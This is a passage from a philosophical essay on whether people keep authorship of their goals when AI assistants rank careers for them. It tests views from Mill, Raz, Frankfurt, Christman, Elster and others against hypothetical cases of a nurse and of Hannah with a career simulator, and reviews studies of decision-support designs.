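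Detecting small effects would also require much larger studies. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups requires about 1,600 people per group, while the experiments here had roughly 50 to 240. Small experiments mostly reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true effects may well be smaller than the published ones. The score of a top-ranked future tends to be too high for a similar reason.

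A year-long study would also need a comparison group, because people's goals change anyway. The nurse's children will be a year older by the end, and she may want different hours for that reason alone. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would have to compare her with similar nurses who used a different assistant or none, and it may be hard to find many who will go a year without one.

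## Whether it matters that people deliberate for themselves

Even a perfect year-long study couldn't show how much the nurse should care who chooses her job. Suppose her assistant has no sponsor, gives her an honest shortlist, and predicts better than she can which job she will be glad she took in five years. It correctly ranks school nursing first, and she accepts without reading about the other nine jobs. Has she lost anything by not weighing the choice herself?

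### What a choice is good for

In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon usefully divides up this question by describing three reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their own choices.

The predictive reason for choosing for oneself is that it is often the best way to get what one will like. Scanlon usually enjoys his dinner at a restaurant more if he orders it himself. But this depends on his state, since he may be drunk or showing off his French, and on who else could choose. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders. Likewise, if an assistant is better than the nurse at predicting what she will like, this reason counts against her choosing for herself.

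The demonstrative reason is that a choice can express the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would like the present more if she picked it, because his choice shows his attention, memory and imagination. He feels the same about his furniture and his lectures, and more strongly about his career and how to live. Better prediction doesn't weaken this reason, since his wife could already choose a better present than he could. But the reason matters more to some people than to others. The nurse may want her working life to reflect her own judgement, or she may work mainly to pay the rent and express herself through the choir she runs.

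The symbolic reason for deciding for oneself is that, where people normally do so, letting someone else decide can look like an admission of incompetence. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner even if someone else would choose a better one. This reason depends on custom. If everyone on the ward lets an assistant pick their jobs, the nurse won't look incompetent for doing the same.

Scanlon uses these reasons to ask when a law may restrict people's choices for their own good. He thinks such a law is likely to seem justified when the possible loss is very serious, people's own choices protect them poorly against it, the law takes away little self-expression, and the tendency to choose badly is widespread. He regards losing the choice over seat belts as trivial. A nurse who willingly hands over a decision needs much less justification than a law does, but the same considerations can help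 her tell which decisions to hand over. For most people, choosing a pension fund is like putting on a seat belt, and choosing a career is more like choosing the anniversary present.

### Practice in choosing

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people need to choose in order to develop. He thought that judgement, perception and even moral preference, like muscles, grow stronger only with use, and that people use them only when they make a choice. Someone who lets the world plan her life needs only the ability to imitate, whereas planning it herself requires her to observe, foresee, gather information, choose between options and then hold to her decision.

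Mill was writing about custom, which he thought deserved some deference as evidence of what other people had learned. But he gave three reasons not to follow it blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow or they may have misread it, their conclusions may not suit a particular person, and conforming merely because something is customary develops none of that person's abilities, even if the custom suits them. An assistant that draws on thousands of careers and knows the nurse well could largely overcome narrow experience and poor fit, but it would still give her no practice in using those abilities. Mill accepted that someone might be "guided in some good path" and kept from harm without using them, but he asked what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be.

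Part of this argument is a prediction that unused judgement gets weaker. If it does, a nurse who accepts every recommendation will be worse at noticing when one is wrong. Her judgement in general is unlikely to weaken, because she makes dozens of difficult judgements on every shift. But Mill also thought that people who follow custom get no practice in "desiring what is best", and working on a ward gives her little practice in that. Most people make only a few decisions about the direction of their lives, so giving up even one could remove a large share of their practice.

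Mill also claims that a person who has developed her abilities is worth more, whatever happens to her. A better prediction can't refute this, but someone who doesn't share the ideal has little reason to accept it. This also differs from the claim that her life goes better for her. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that autonomy could be a form of personal excellence without adding to a person's well-being.

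Mill approved of following custom intelligently, which also narrows his objection. If the nurse reads why the assistant put school nursing first, checks the reasons against what she knows and agrees, she has used most of the abilities on his list. The objection applies in full only if she accepts the ranking without reading the reasons.

### Being the author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. For Raz, this requires a sound mind, independence from other people's control, and an adequate range of options. His best-known example is a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall notes that even if nobody pushed or tricked him, the man can't live on his own terms because his only remaining choices are trivial.

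A shortlist of ten good careers gives the nurse far more than that, so a lack of options can't be what threatens her authorship. Wall adds a case closer to hers, using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone has almost no options but gets the life she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it. An assistant that predicted perfectly and acted on its predictions would give people this kind of life. Wall thinks such a life is deficient because the person can't shape it herself.

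Such a person passes the control test, since a different goal would have brought her a different life. If Wall is right, passing that test isn't enough for authorship, because she must also do some of the steering. But his judgement rests on an intuition that may have another source. In real life, anyone who supplies us with exactly what we would have chosen could stop at any time, and it is hard to ignore that possibility when judging her case. Wall also assumes, without argument, that autonomy is part of well-being.

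A better argument for authorship starts from the possibility that good lives have no single correct ranking. Suppose school nursing would give the nurse time and calm, midwifery would give her skill and intensity, and neither life would be better for her overall. Then no assistant could predict which is better, however much it knew, because neither is. It might still predict that she would choose midwifery, but that prediction wouldn't give her a reason to choose it.

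On this view, choosing helps to settle what the nurse's life is about. Raz thought that people partly create their own reasons and values by choosing, although *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds him unclear about what kind of reasons these are. If two lives are equally good, taking the one the assistant ranks first would be no worse than tossing a coin. But the ranking makes that one look better, so the nurse may never learn that the decision was hers to make.

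### Choices that change the person who makes them

Prediction faces a further problem when the choice will change the person who later judges the result. Ji takes the idea of opting from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose mid-1980s essay *Opting* sets out four conditions for it: the decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires, she can't go back, she knows both of these things, and she continues to compare her life with the one she rejected. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry. Many people never face such a decision. A move to school nursing probably doesn't qualify, but emigrating or having a first child might.

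People usually count a choice as rational if it is the best way to satisfy the chooser's desires, given her beliefs. Opting replaces those desires and beliefs with new ones she can't know in advance. In a later version of the essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. A perfect assistant could have told him that he would be boring and happy, but not whether to judge the choice by his old standards or his new ones. Carroll and colleagues' Bob, who comes to love conspiracy theories, raises the same problem.

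The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people in this position often can't even put a value on one of their options. In Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, a person's friends have all become vampires and recommend it warmly, but say that no human can understand what it is like. An everyday example is durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never tasted it can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers. Paul argues that the same problem arises in deciding whether to have a first child, with far more at stake.

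An assistant could answer with statistics on how people like the user felt after making the same choice. In a talk on the same subject, Paul considers a woman who is happily child-free, although all the evidence indicates that she would be much happier as a parent. If she aims only to be as satisfied as possible, she should replace her present self with one whose values she doesn't share. Paul calls this a kind of self-alienation. Paul thinks a person should still weigh the evidence, but from their own point of view, and in the end choose according to whether they want to find out who they will become.

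Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* argues that the decisions Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe, in which something that happens after the choice transforms the person, pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. If that is right, a well-informed assistant could be an excellent guide to them. Chang contrasts them with decisions in which the choosing itself transforms the person. An assistant couldn't easily make that kind of decision for someone. A nurse might become a different person by committing herself to caring for the dying, but accepting the option an assistant ranked first wouldn't change her in that way.

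Some people change their values slowly and on purpose. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes starting a doctorate in Classics at Berkeley in her early twenties with only a vague idea that it would lead to a fulfilling life. She struggled through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She uses the term "aspiration" for this effort to come to love something whose value she only partly saw. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, such as taking up jogging to have more energy, where the person knows in advance what she will gain.

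An assistant can help the jogger a great deal because she can tell it what counts as success. Callard couldn't have done that. She calls her career as a classicist "brief and doomed", so an assistant that predicted it accurately might have advised her to skip it. But she also remembers the freedom of carrying a whole world in her head, and her gratitude to the generations of scribes who had copied the texts. A system that scored her options by what she valued as a student would have given these little weight, because she learned to value them by doing the work.

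*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book on aspiration, objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, not a desire for it. Perhaps most people who study music or Greek enjoy what they have encountered so far and want more. If so, an assistant has a desire to work with, and the aspirant is closer to the jogger. Even on Callard's view, an assistant could set exercises and suggest books as a good tutor does. She counts a change as a person's own work if they make it in response to what they see as reasons, and getting help doesn't prevent that.

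### What would show that ranked lives do harm

Ji builds on Ullmann-Margalit, Paul and Callard to argue that AI threatens what Ji calls meta-capacity, the ability to form, test, revise, contest and act on possible futures. The idea comes from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that people learn to aspire from institutions, role models and chances to experiment, and that these are unequally distributed. In Ji's view, a ranked list of careers turns a question about what kind of life to live into one about which path is most likely to succeed. A person who takes that path may do well but be no better, and perhaps worse, at facing the next such question.

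Ji's argument departs from its source, Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguishes opting from drifting and converting by how the person sees her situation. A drifter doesn't notice that her decisions are big, and a convert feels that there is no other way. A nurse who believes she faces a real and momentous choice is doing neither, no matter who drew up her list of options. To call her choice an illusion, Ji needs a stricter standard, under which the nurse must also be able to understand, revise and contest the future on offer. That standard is reasonable, but many 18-year-olds who chose a degree before chatbots existed would also fail it, so failing it isn't enough to show that AI has made things worse.

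To test Ji's argument, researchers could randomly assign people who are about to choose a career to get a ranked list of careers, the same careers unranked with questions about what matters to them, a meeting with a human adviser, or no help. Six months later, they could ask everyone which alternatives they gave up and what would change their minds, and then give them a new decision to make without AI. Ji's argument predicts that people who got the ranked list would feel they had chosen as freely as anyone else, but would do worse on the questions and the new decision. If they felt less ownership of their choice, as people with AI-written goals did, the list might still have harmed them, but without creating much of an illusion that they had chosen freely. If they handled the new decision as well as the others, that would count against the claim about weakened capacity.

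The comparison groups matter most for the people Ji worries about most, those with few trusted guides and little room for mistakes. Ji expects that an AI recommendation may become their dominant map of the future. But if a person would otherwise have had no adviser, even a flawed map may show her possibilities she would have missed. The experiment could find that AI recommendations harm people with good advisers and help people with none, the reverse of what Ji expects.

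Ji also asks that these systems disclose the limits of what they can predict about a person's future, fit their advice to her circumstances, and record their assumptions, and that institutions give second chances to people misled by the advice. Most of these changes would be worthwhile even if the experiment's results contradicted the theory.

### The case for letting the machine choose

People who deliberate alone also make predictable mistakes, which often hurt their future selves. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Brave New World?* that AI "choice engines" could prevent many of these mistakes. A choice engine uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend a choice. It might label three cars Good, Better and Best, or mark one "Best For You" and show the others on request.

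Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another and will save $2,000 in fuel, in today's money. To these buyers, the saving would seem worth $320 to $780, so they would buy the cheaper car and end up $1,200 poorer. Information alone may not help the people who need it most. Sunstein reports that calorie labels seem to have less effect on people with self-control problems. A choice engine could tailor its help to each person.

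Sunstein believes that choice engines can do this while preserving autonomy, because people remain free to reject the recommendation. He prefers to give people a lot of freedom because they care about different things. He also warns that the law will need to guard against biased or manipulative choice engines, but the nurse's imagined assistant is neither.

This argument is powerful in her case. Retraining costs money now and brings its benefits years later, a kind of trade people misjudge. If being the author of her life means living by her own aims, a tool that stops her from giving those aims too little weight makes her more of an author. The tool also saves time: if comparing careers properly would take 40 hours, she could spend those hours with her children, which is why she wanted to change jobs.

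But someone who always takes "Best For You" keeps all of her options without getting the practice in using her judgement that Mill cared about. Sunstein's argument also relies on his explicit premise that a rational person should add up the well-being of her present and future selves. This works for fuel bills, because her future self will want the money too. It is much less clear how to add up well-being for the man who feared becoming a boring father.

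Gerald Dworkin gave a different reason not to worry much about having fewer decisions to make. His *Is more choice better than less?* (1982) argues that an extra option can make people worse off even though they don't have to take it, according to the course notes in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*. One of his examples, discussed in further notes from Pomona College, is prenatal testing. Before these tests existed, having a child with Down's syndrome was a matter of chance. With testing and legal abortion, it has become more a matter of choice, so other people may hold parents responsible for it, even parents who would never use the option.

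In the same way, the nurse didn't have to justify staying on nights until an assistant showed her ten better jobs. Now she has to decide to stay, and her family may ask why. Letting the assistant decide could spare her this, but an assistant that chooses better than people do is itself an extra option. Once everyone has one, a nurse who prefers to decide for herself may have to defend that preference too, especially if her choice turns out badly.

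Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, argues, against Dworkin and others, that rich societies should keep expanding choice. People change more than they expect to, so they have reason to keep options open, and they need to explore before they commit. But Schmidt is writing about how much choice a society should offer, and it doesn't follow that each person should weigh every option herself. Someone could want a world with thousands of careers and also want a machine to search through them for her.

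The nurse might even decide, after careful thought, not to deliberate at all. Wall discusses a similar case from Mill, who believed that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely but still called those marriages a form of slavery. Wall thinks that autonomy has to continue throughout a life. If an autonomous choice at the start were enough, the nurse could hand everything over to her assistant at 40 and still count as autonomous at 80. Wall still leaves room for binding commitments, such as an equal marriage, because making them is one way people lead their own lives.

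By this standard, the nurse can delegate a job search but can't permanently hand over the running of her whole life. Delegating can even protect her plans. Wall notes that some options entice people away from what they want, as the Sirens' songs lured sailors. A nurse who always says yes to overtime might sensibly tell her assistant to hide the offers.

### Delegating means and delegating ends

These arguments again favour letting the assistant handle the means while the nurse sets the ends. She would be delegating an end if she asked the assistant what she ought to want and adopted its answer.

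This works well when her goal is clear, but people often discover their goals by comparing ways to reach them. Suppose she looks closely at school nursing and remembers that she wants her summers free, then looks at medical sales and realizes how much she would miss her patients. Her goal now has three parts instead of one. Even a faithful assistant, if it had taken over the search at the start, would have served only the part she had mentioned.

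A good enough assistant might foresee what she would discover, since it knows about many other nurses. But what she discovered could depend on the order in which she considered her options. If she had studied medical sales first, she might have started thinking about paying off the mortgage and ended up with a different goal that was just as much her own. There would then be no single goal for the assistant to foresee. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) asks whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to base them on.

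Someone using an AI assistant to look for a job can safely delegate a comparison if making it herself is unlikely to change what she is looking for. Comparing hospice work with medical sales might teach her a lot about how she wants to live, but comparing two almost identical index funds will not. Many comparisons are instructive early in a search, but few are once her goal has settled. She could therefore spend an evening or two studying three or four very different jobs herself, then let the assistant search the other 10,000.

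A recommendation can also help the nurse find out what she wants. *Big Decisions* quotes a poem by Piet Hein that advises tossing a coin when you can't make up your mind, because while it is in the air you will suddenly know what you are hoping for. If the nurse sees "school nursing" at the top of the list and is disappointed, she has learned something that the ranking left out. This works only if she still feels free to ignore the result.

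For the biggest decisions, Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking one large step into several small, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before accepting a post there. The nurse could spend a week in a school, and her assistant could arrange it. But people also drift into careers by small steps, each of which commits them a little further. A trial week is safer if she sets a date for her decision and keeps her hospital post during the trial.

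## When a changed goal is still a person's own

If an AI helped change what the nurse wants during her trial week, some people will say that her new goal isn't really hers. The obvious reply is that nobody's goals are free of outside influence. She may have gone into nursing because an aunt did, or because a teacher praised her patience. If nursing was still her own choice, why should an AI's influence count against her new goal?

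The reply is right that a person can own a goal that others have influenced. As Christman writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), "no person is self-made", and if owning a goal meant forming it alone, nobody would own any. But some kinds of influence differ from others. A colleague who tells the nurse that school nurses get long summers and a hypnotist who makes her adore schools have both changed what she wants, but only the colleague has taught her anything. The objection calls for a test that separates learning from manipulation and applies equally to people and machines.

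Philosophers have proposed several, and a single case shows how they differ. Hannah is 18 and has wanted to be a doctor since she was 12. She spends a summer with a machine that simulates careers, and she sees 500 of them for ten minutes each, about 83 hours in all. By September she wants to be a gardener. The summer could have gone in different ways:

- **Even:** The machine shows a good day and a bad day in every career. Hannah decides what to see next and when to stop.
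- **Staged:** The machine shows gardening on June mornings and medicine at the end of night shifts. Every scene is accurate.
- **Closed:** The machine tells her, falsely, that no medical school will take her, and shows her 500 other careers.
- **Conditioned:** Whenever gardening appears, the machine adds a signal that causes intense pleasure whatever is on the screen. She comes to love gardening and is glad that she does.

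### Wanting what one wants

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) uses people's wants about their own wants to explain what makes a desire someone's own. He compares three drug addicts who are equally unable to resist. The first hates his craving and fights it, so when he gives in, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. The second never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He can't control his will, but Frankfurt thinks he has made it his own by wanting it.

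The test explains why we would hesitate to call gardening Hannah's goal if she felt drawn to it the way people feel drawn to their phones and wished she didn't. It also answers the worry about aunts, because only her present attitude matters, not where the desire came from.

But that is also its weakness, because a thorough manipulator can produce the approval along with the desire. Conditioned Hannah passes, and so does Bob once he has come to love conspiracy theories. Frankfurt, who was writing about free will and moral responsibility, accepts that somebody else may have produced a person's will. In a footnote, he supposes that another person deliberately got the happy addict addicted, and concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. That may be correct about blame, but Frankfurt's approach is too lenient as a test of whether a desire is the person's own.

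A person's wants about her wants may even have a worse history than the wants themselves. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she were free of such disobedient feelings. A test like Frankfurt's favours the wish to obey, yet the reluctance looks more like her own. Similarly, if conditioned Hannah sometimes misses medicine and is ashamed of missing it, the longing may be the best remaining clue to what she would otherwise have wanted.

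### Accepting how the goal came about

Christman's remedy is to look at the history of the desire. Under his conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

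This test can distinguish the staged summer from the even one. Suppose somebody shows Hannah a record of what she saw, with the date and time of every scene. If she feels tricked and would have objected at the time, the goal fails. If she says she has dug her grandfather's allotment in January and knew what the film left out, the goal passes.

In some ordinary cases, though, resistance at the time is a poor guide. A boy who fights every piano lesson his parents force on him may be a devoted pianist at 30, and it would be odd to deny that his love of music is his own. Christman's 2009 version, which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*, handles this case better. Under it, a value isn't a person's own if, after sustained reflection on how she came to hold it, she would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The pianist wouldn't feel or judge this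 about his love of music, so it counts as his. Quante objects that this test may be too weak if it excludes only deep alienation. Hannah might learn about the June mornings and feel only mildly cheated, and the goal would then count as hers.

The conditioned summer is the hardest case. Christman himself points out, in criticising a similar view, that conditioning can be so strong that a person still identifies with a desire after she learns where it came from. Hannah might read the record and feel grateful for the signal. His conditions exclude her only if the conditioning has interfered with her reflection. To show that it has, we would need to say how it differs from the influence of a great teacher, who also changes how pupils think about their lives, but the test was supposed to supply that distinction.

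We also can't simply ban the signal. Christman notes that for any strange way of forming choices, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. If Hannah had inherited the family nursery and asked the machine to make her love the work, the signal would have been a tool she used on herself.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls the result an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they think they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he expected to go without them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster uses this point against the idea that a fair society is one that satisfies people's wants, which implies that the fox loses nothing when he is kept from grapes he doesn't want.

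This test fits selectors better than the other tests do. If the company behind the closed summer cited Hannah's contentment as proof that it had served her well, it would be using an effect of the lie to defend the lie. An assistant would be doing the same if it left day-shift jobs off the nurse's list for a year and then cited her lack of interest in them to justify the omission.

However, adapting to what is possible is often wise. If Hannah faints at the sight of blood and sets out to find something else to love, she too is fitting her wants to her options. Elster approves of doing this deliberately and calls it character planning. Colburn agrees that it differs from the fox's case but says Elster never explains why. Having a cause can't be the difference, since both changes have causes. The fault can't be that the fox's change is unconscious either, since people get hungry and sleepy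 without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

Colburn attributes the problem to covert influence, where the person cannot be aware of what explains her preference. The fox can hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, knows why she changed. If Colburn is right, the problem is the concealment rather than the narrowing, which brings us back to something close to Christman's test.

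Elster's test also misses manipulation that leaves every option open. Hannah knew throughout the staged summer that she could still apply to medical school, but 83 hours of well-chosen scenes made her stop wanting to.

### What she would want if she knew everything

Perhaps how Hannah came to have a goal matters less than whether she would keep it if she understood what she was choosing. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and reasoned without mistakes. An example from Muehlhauser and crazy88, in a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why the definition uses "want" twice. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would advise her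 to.

This theory handles the staged summer well, because a fully informed Hannah would know about the mud in January as well as the mornings in June. But it is a theory of what is good for her, and a goal can be her own without being good for her. Most people have a few goals they would drop if they knew more, and those goals are still their own.

A deeper doubt is whether "what she would want if fully informed" has an answer. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable, for reasons that Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out. A person's outlook changes over time, so there would be many fully informed versions of her, and they might disagree. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave her unable to experience another without prejudice. Having her live each life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the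 end might not solve this, because remembering a nun's life with a gambler's memories alongside it may be nothing like having lived it. The process might also drive her mad. If she survived it, she might look down on her ordinary self as someone better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks how a person can compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life in art with one in business, when each would make her someone different. According to Murphy (1999), Rosati also holds that the desires of an idealised self would have no authority over the real person.

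When Railton wrote, nobody could show a person thousands of possible lives. A machine that can do so makes the dispute more practical, but both ways of simulating those lives have a problem. If the simulation leaves Hannah's values alone, she sees gardening as it looks to a would-be doctor, who doesn't yet care whether the soil drains. If it gives her a gardener's values for ten minutes, she learns what the work means to a gardener, but she no longer has a single set of values for comparing the two careers. Suppose the doctor she might become rates medicine 9 and gardening 4, while the gardener rates medicine 4 and gardening 9. Simulating another 498 careers would add more sets of ratings without providing a rule for combining them.

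The order of the careers could matter too, as it could for the nurse. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith worries that differences caused by order might remain even after a person had learned everything. Researchers could now test a modest version of this by showing similar people the same careers in different random orders. If their goals diverged, there would be little reason to call any one of them the informed choice. If their goals converged, Sobel's doubt would weaken, but only somewhat, because everyone would have seen the careers in the same format. Ten-minute scenes may favor work that looks good on a screen, such as gardening, over work that doesn't, such as tax law. Loeb (1995) raised the manner of presentation as a problem for full-information accounts.

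Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and trade, as in a parliament. They offer this as a way for an AI to estimate what someone values, not to define it, and an estimate needn't be perfect. But somebody has to choose the members. If 90 of the 500 Hannahs worked outdoors and 40 in medicine, and each voted for the kind of work she knew, outdoor work would beat medicine because of who drew up the list of careers.

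### Being able to change course

A different approach is to judge the process while it is happening. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays on AI and changing values, Ammann (2023) calls some value changes legitimate and others illegitimate based on how they came about, regardless of whether the new value is good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommender system offers, and much of it is jazz.

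Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends largely on how much the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. By that standard, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's has elements of both. Ammann offers this as a starting point and accepts that it would rule out some good changes. For example, pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful wouldn't be legitimate unless people could somehow back out.

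This test is more practical than the others because an observer can check during the summer whether Hannah is able to pause, ask for different scenes and leave. Nobody has to guess what she would want if she knew everything, or wait for her verdict on a history that may have shaped that verdict. But a formal right to stop does little for someone who doesn't know that she is being steered. Staged Hannah could have asked to see gardening in the rain, but it never occurred to her. The test works only if she knows enough about the process to use her power over it. It can also be too strict, since people sensibly sign up for things they can't leave halfway, such as a month at sea.

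Carlsmith considers whether a method is manipulative if it would have worked with any message. The pleasure signal fits this test, because it could have made Hannah love plumbing just as easily. But so does growing up somewhere, since most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had been born there. And some suspicious influences do depend on their message. Carlsmith imagines a novel, with no falsehoods or errors of logic, that regularly turns readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it an insight.

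The table shows how Hannah's new goal fares. It assumes she would object to the staging and the lie if she found out about them.

| Test | Even | Staged | Closed | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptance of the history | Pass | Fail | Fail | Disputed |
| No adaptation to narrowed options | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Full information | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
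| Power to change course | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fail |

The full-information condition can't be applied, because nobody knows what a fully informed Hannah would want. Of the remaining conditions, whether she accepts how her goal came about decides most cases, and whether she can still change course helps where that condition is weakest. Requiring both seems the best available reading of the ownership test. It rules out the staging, the lie and the signal without ruling out every influence, and it would also rule out an aunt hiding the letter from medical school.

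So machine influence isn't special in principle, but it is easier to get wrong on a large scale, because a machine can tailor 500 scenes to one person and keep adjusting them, which few people could do. The even summer isn't neutral either, since someone had to decide what counts as a career. A list based on job titles might include 30 kinds of doctor and one kind of gardener, while a list weighted by the number of people in each job would be mostly shop, office and care work. Hannah can accept such choices, as she accepts having grown up in one town rather than another, if she can find out about them and ask for a different list.

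### Whether value depends on what she wants

How much ownership matters depends partly on a question in metaethics, the study of what value is. Subjectivists about well-being hold that a person's own desires make things good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) stresses that, on this view, desires create the value rather than respond to value that was already there. If gardening is good for Hannah because she wants it, then the conditioning made it good for her. On this view, someone who shapes her desires also changes what is good for her, and can afterwards say truthfully that she has what is good for her.

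Most subjectivists avoid this by counting only the desires Hannah would have under better conditions, such as full information. David Enoch objects that subjectivists can't justify this improvement. Sobel sets out his argument and answers it. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, it seems pointless to improve Hannah's desires unless there is already a right answer about what is good for her that they should match.

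Sobel replies that information has a simpler purpose, which is to show her what each option is really like. Someone comparing ice creams rinses her mouth so that she tastes the ice cream and not the toothpaste, and she can do this without assuming that one flavour is objectively best. This is a good answer for the staged summer, where Hannah got a false impression of both jobs. It helps less with conditioning, since she could know every fact about gardening and still love it only because of the signal.

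Carlsmith, who had leaned towards this kind of subjectivism, doubts that any procedure for improving a person's values can have the final word. A brainwashed person may well endorse her brainwashing, so endorsing one's own new values isn't enough to justify them. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with patterns of light that he can't currently understand and calls a world of happy puppies a terrible mistake. Carlsmith concludes that such future selves are only advisers, whom nobody has to obey, and that people have to create their values partly by choosing.

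If he is right, a forecast that a better-informed Hannah would choose gardening is one more fact for her to consider, and she may reject it. That is a reason not to let an assistant act on the forecast for her. His view helps less once the conditioning has worked, because by then the Hannah making the choice already loves gardening. For a subjectivist, protection therefore has to come early, while she might still object.

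Realists think that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. This can seem far-fetched for personal pursuits, where, as Kirwin observes, it seems perfectly acceptable for people to value different things. If two people like different ice creams, neither is mistaken. But a realist can hold that many kinds of life are good and still say that some goals are better than others. On this view, Hannah's conditioning would not have made gardening good for her, and an AI that understood value better than she does might be able to correct her.

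Even if an AI is right about which goal is better, that does not give it the authority to change a person's goal, just as a dentist who is right about a tooth still may not drill it without the patient's consent. It is also hard to know whether the AI is right. Researchers can check its salary forecasts against what people earned, but they have no such record for whether medicine is a better life than gardening. The AI's agreement with thoughtful people would be some evidence, though not much if its makers had trained it to win those people's approval.

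Suppose the AI is right that Hannah should be a doctor because her region has too few. It could show her the waiting lists and let her talk to patients. If she went back to medicine for that reason, she would have learned something. If the AI used the pleasure signal instead, she would still have the better goal, but the patients' need would not be why she wanted it.

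## Designs and laws meant to keep people in charge of their goals

Hannah owns her new goal if she would accept how she came to have it and can still change course. Designers can make both easier by changing when a person states her goal, which options she sees and how quickly she can say yes. Most experiments on such designs measure how well people avoid mistakes in pursuing a goal, so they provide less evidence about whether the goal stays their own.

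### Stating the goal before seeing the options

If the nurse sees ten careers first, she may build her criteria around that list. The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask what she wants, what she would give up for it and what she refuses to do, and to save her answers before searching for careers.

*SwitchTube* (2026) describes a video app that lets people switch between searching and exploring recommendations. The researchers had earlier found that search often supports people's own goals on YouTube, but they note that recommendations may work better when someone wants to find something new. A nurse who has no idea what she wants to do next is looking for something new.

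The closest experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

| Who found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
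|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice after a decision, a wait or a click | 57% | 27% |

The three kinds of obstacle didn't differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a short wait. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with either kind of advice than with no AI. People found the versions with obstacles more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that bases its designs on user ratings might therefore remove the obstacles.

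Choosing an ingredient differs from stating a goal. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closer, because some participants filled in a survey of their own values before seeing the values attributed to the AI. According to the title, seeing the AI's values made people rely on it less. But no group stated its own values and then worked with an ordinary assistant, as the nurse would.

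AI can also help people work out their answers. *PreCare* (2025) tested AI assistants for advance care planning, in which people record what medical care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Participants wrote more with the assistants, and several said they had considered things they had never thought of before. Two preferred to work without the assistants. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that a chatbot first help people find a broad goal they care about, then have them compare the future they want with the obstacles they face now.

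People who state their goals before seeing any options forget roughly half of them. If the nurse's first answers were final, the search would never take account of her wish for free summers, which she had not mentioned. She needs to be able to add to her answers after seeing some options, and she could check a saved copy of the original to see what has changed.

### Trying out a goal without adopting it

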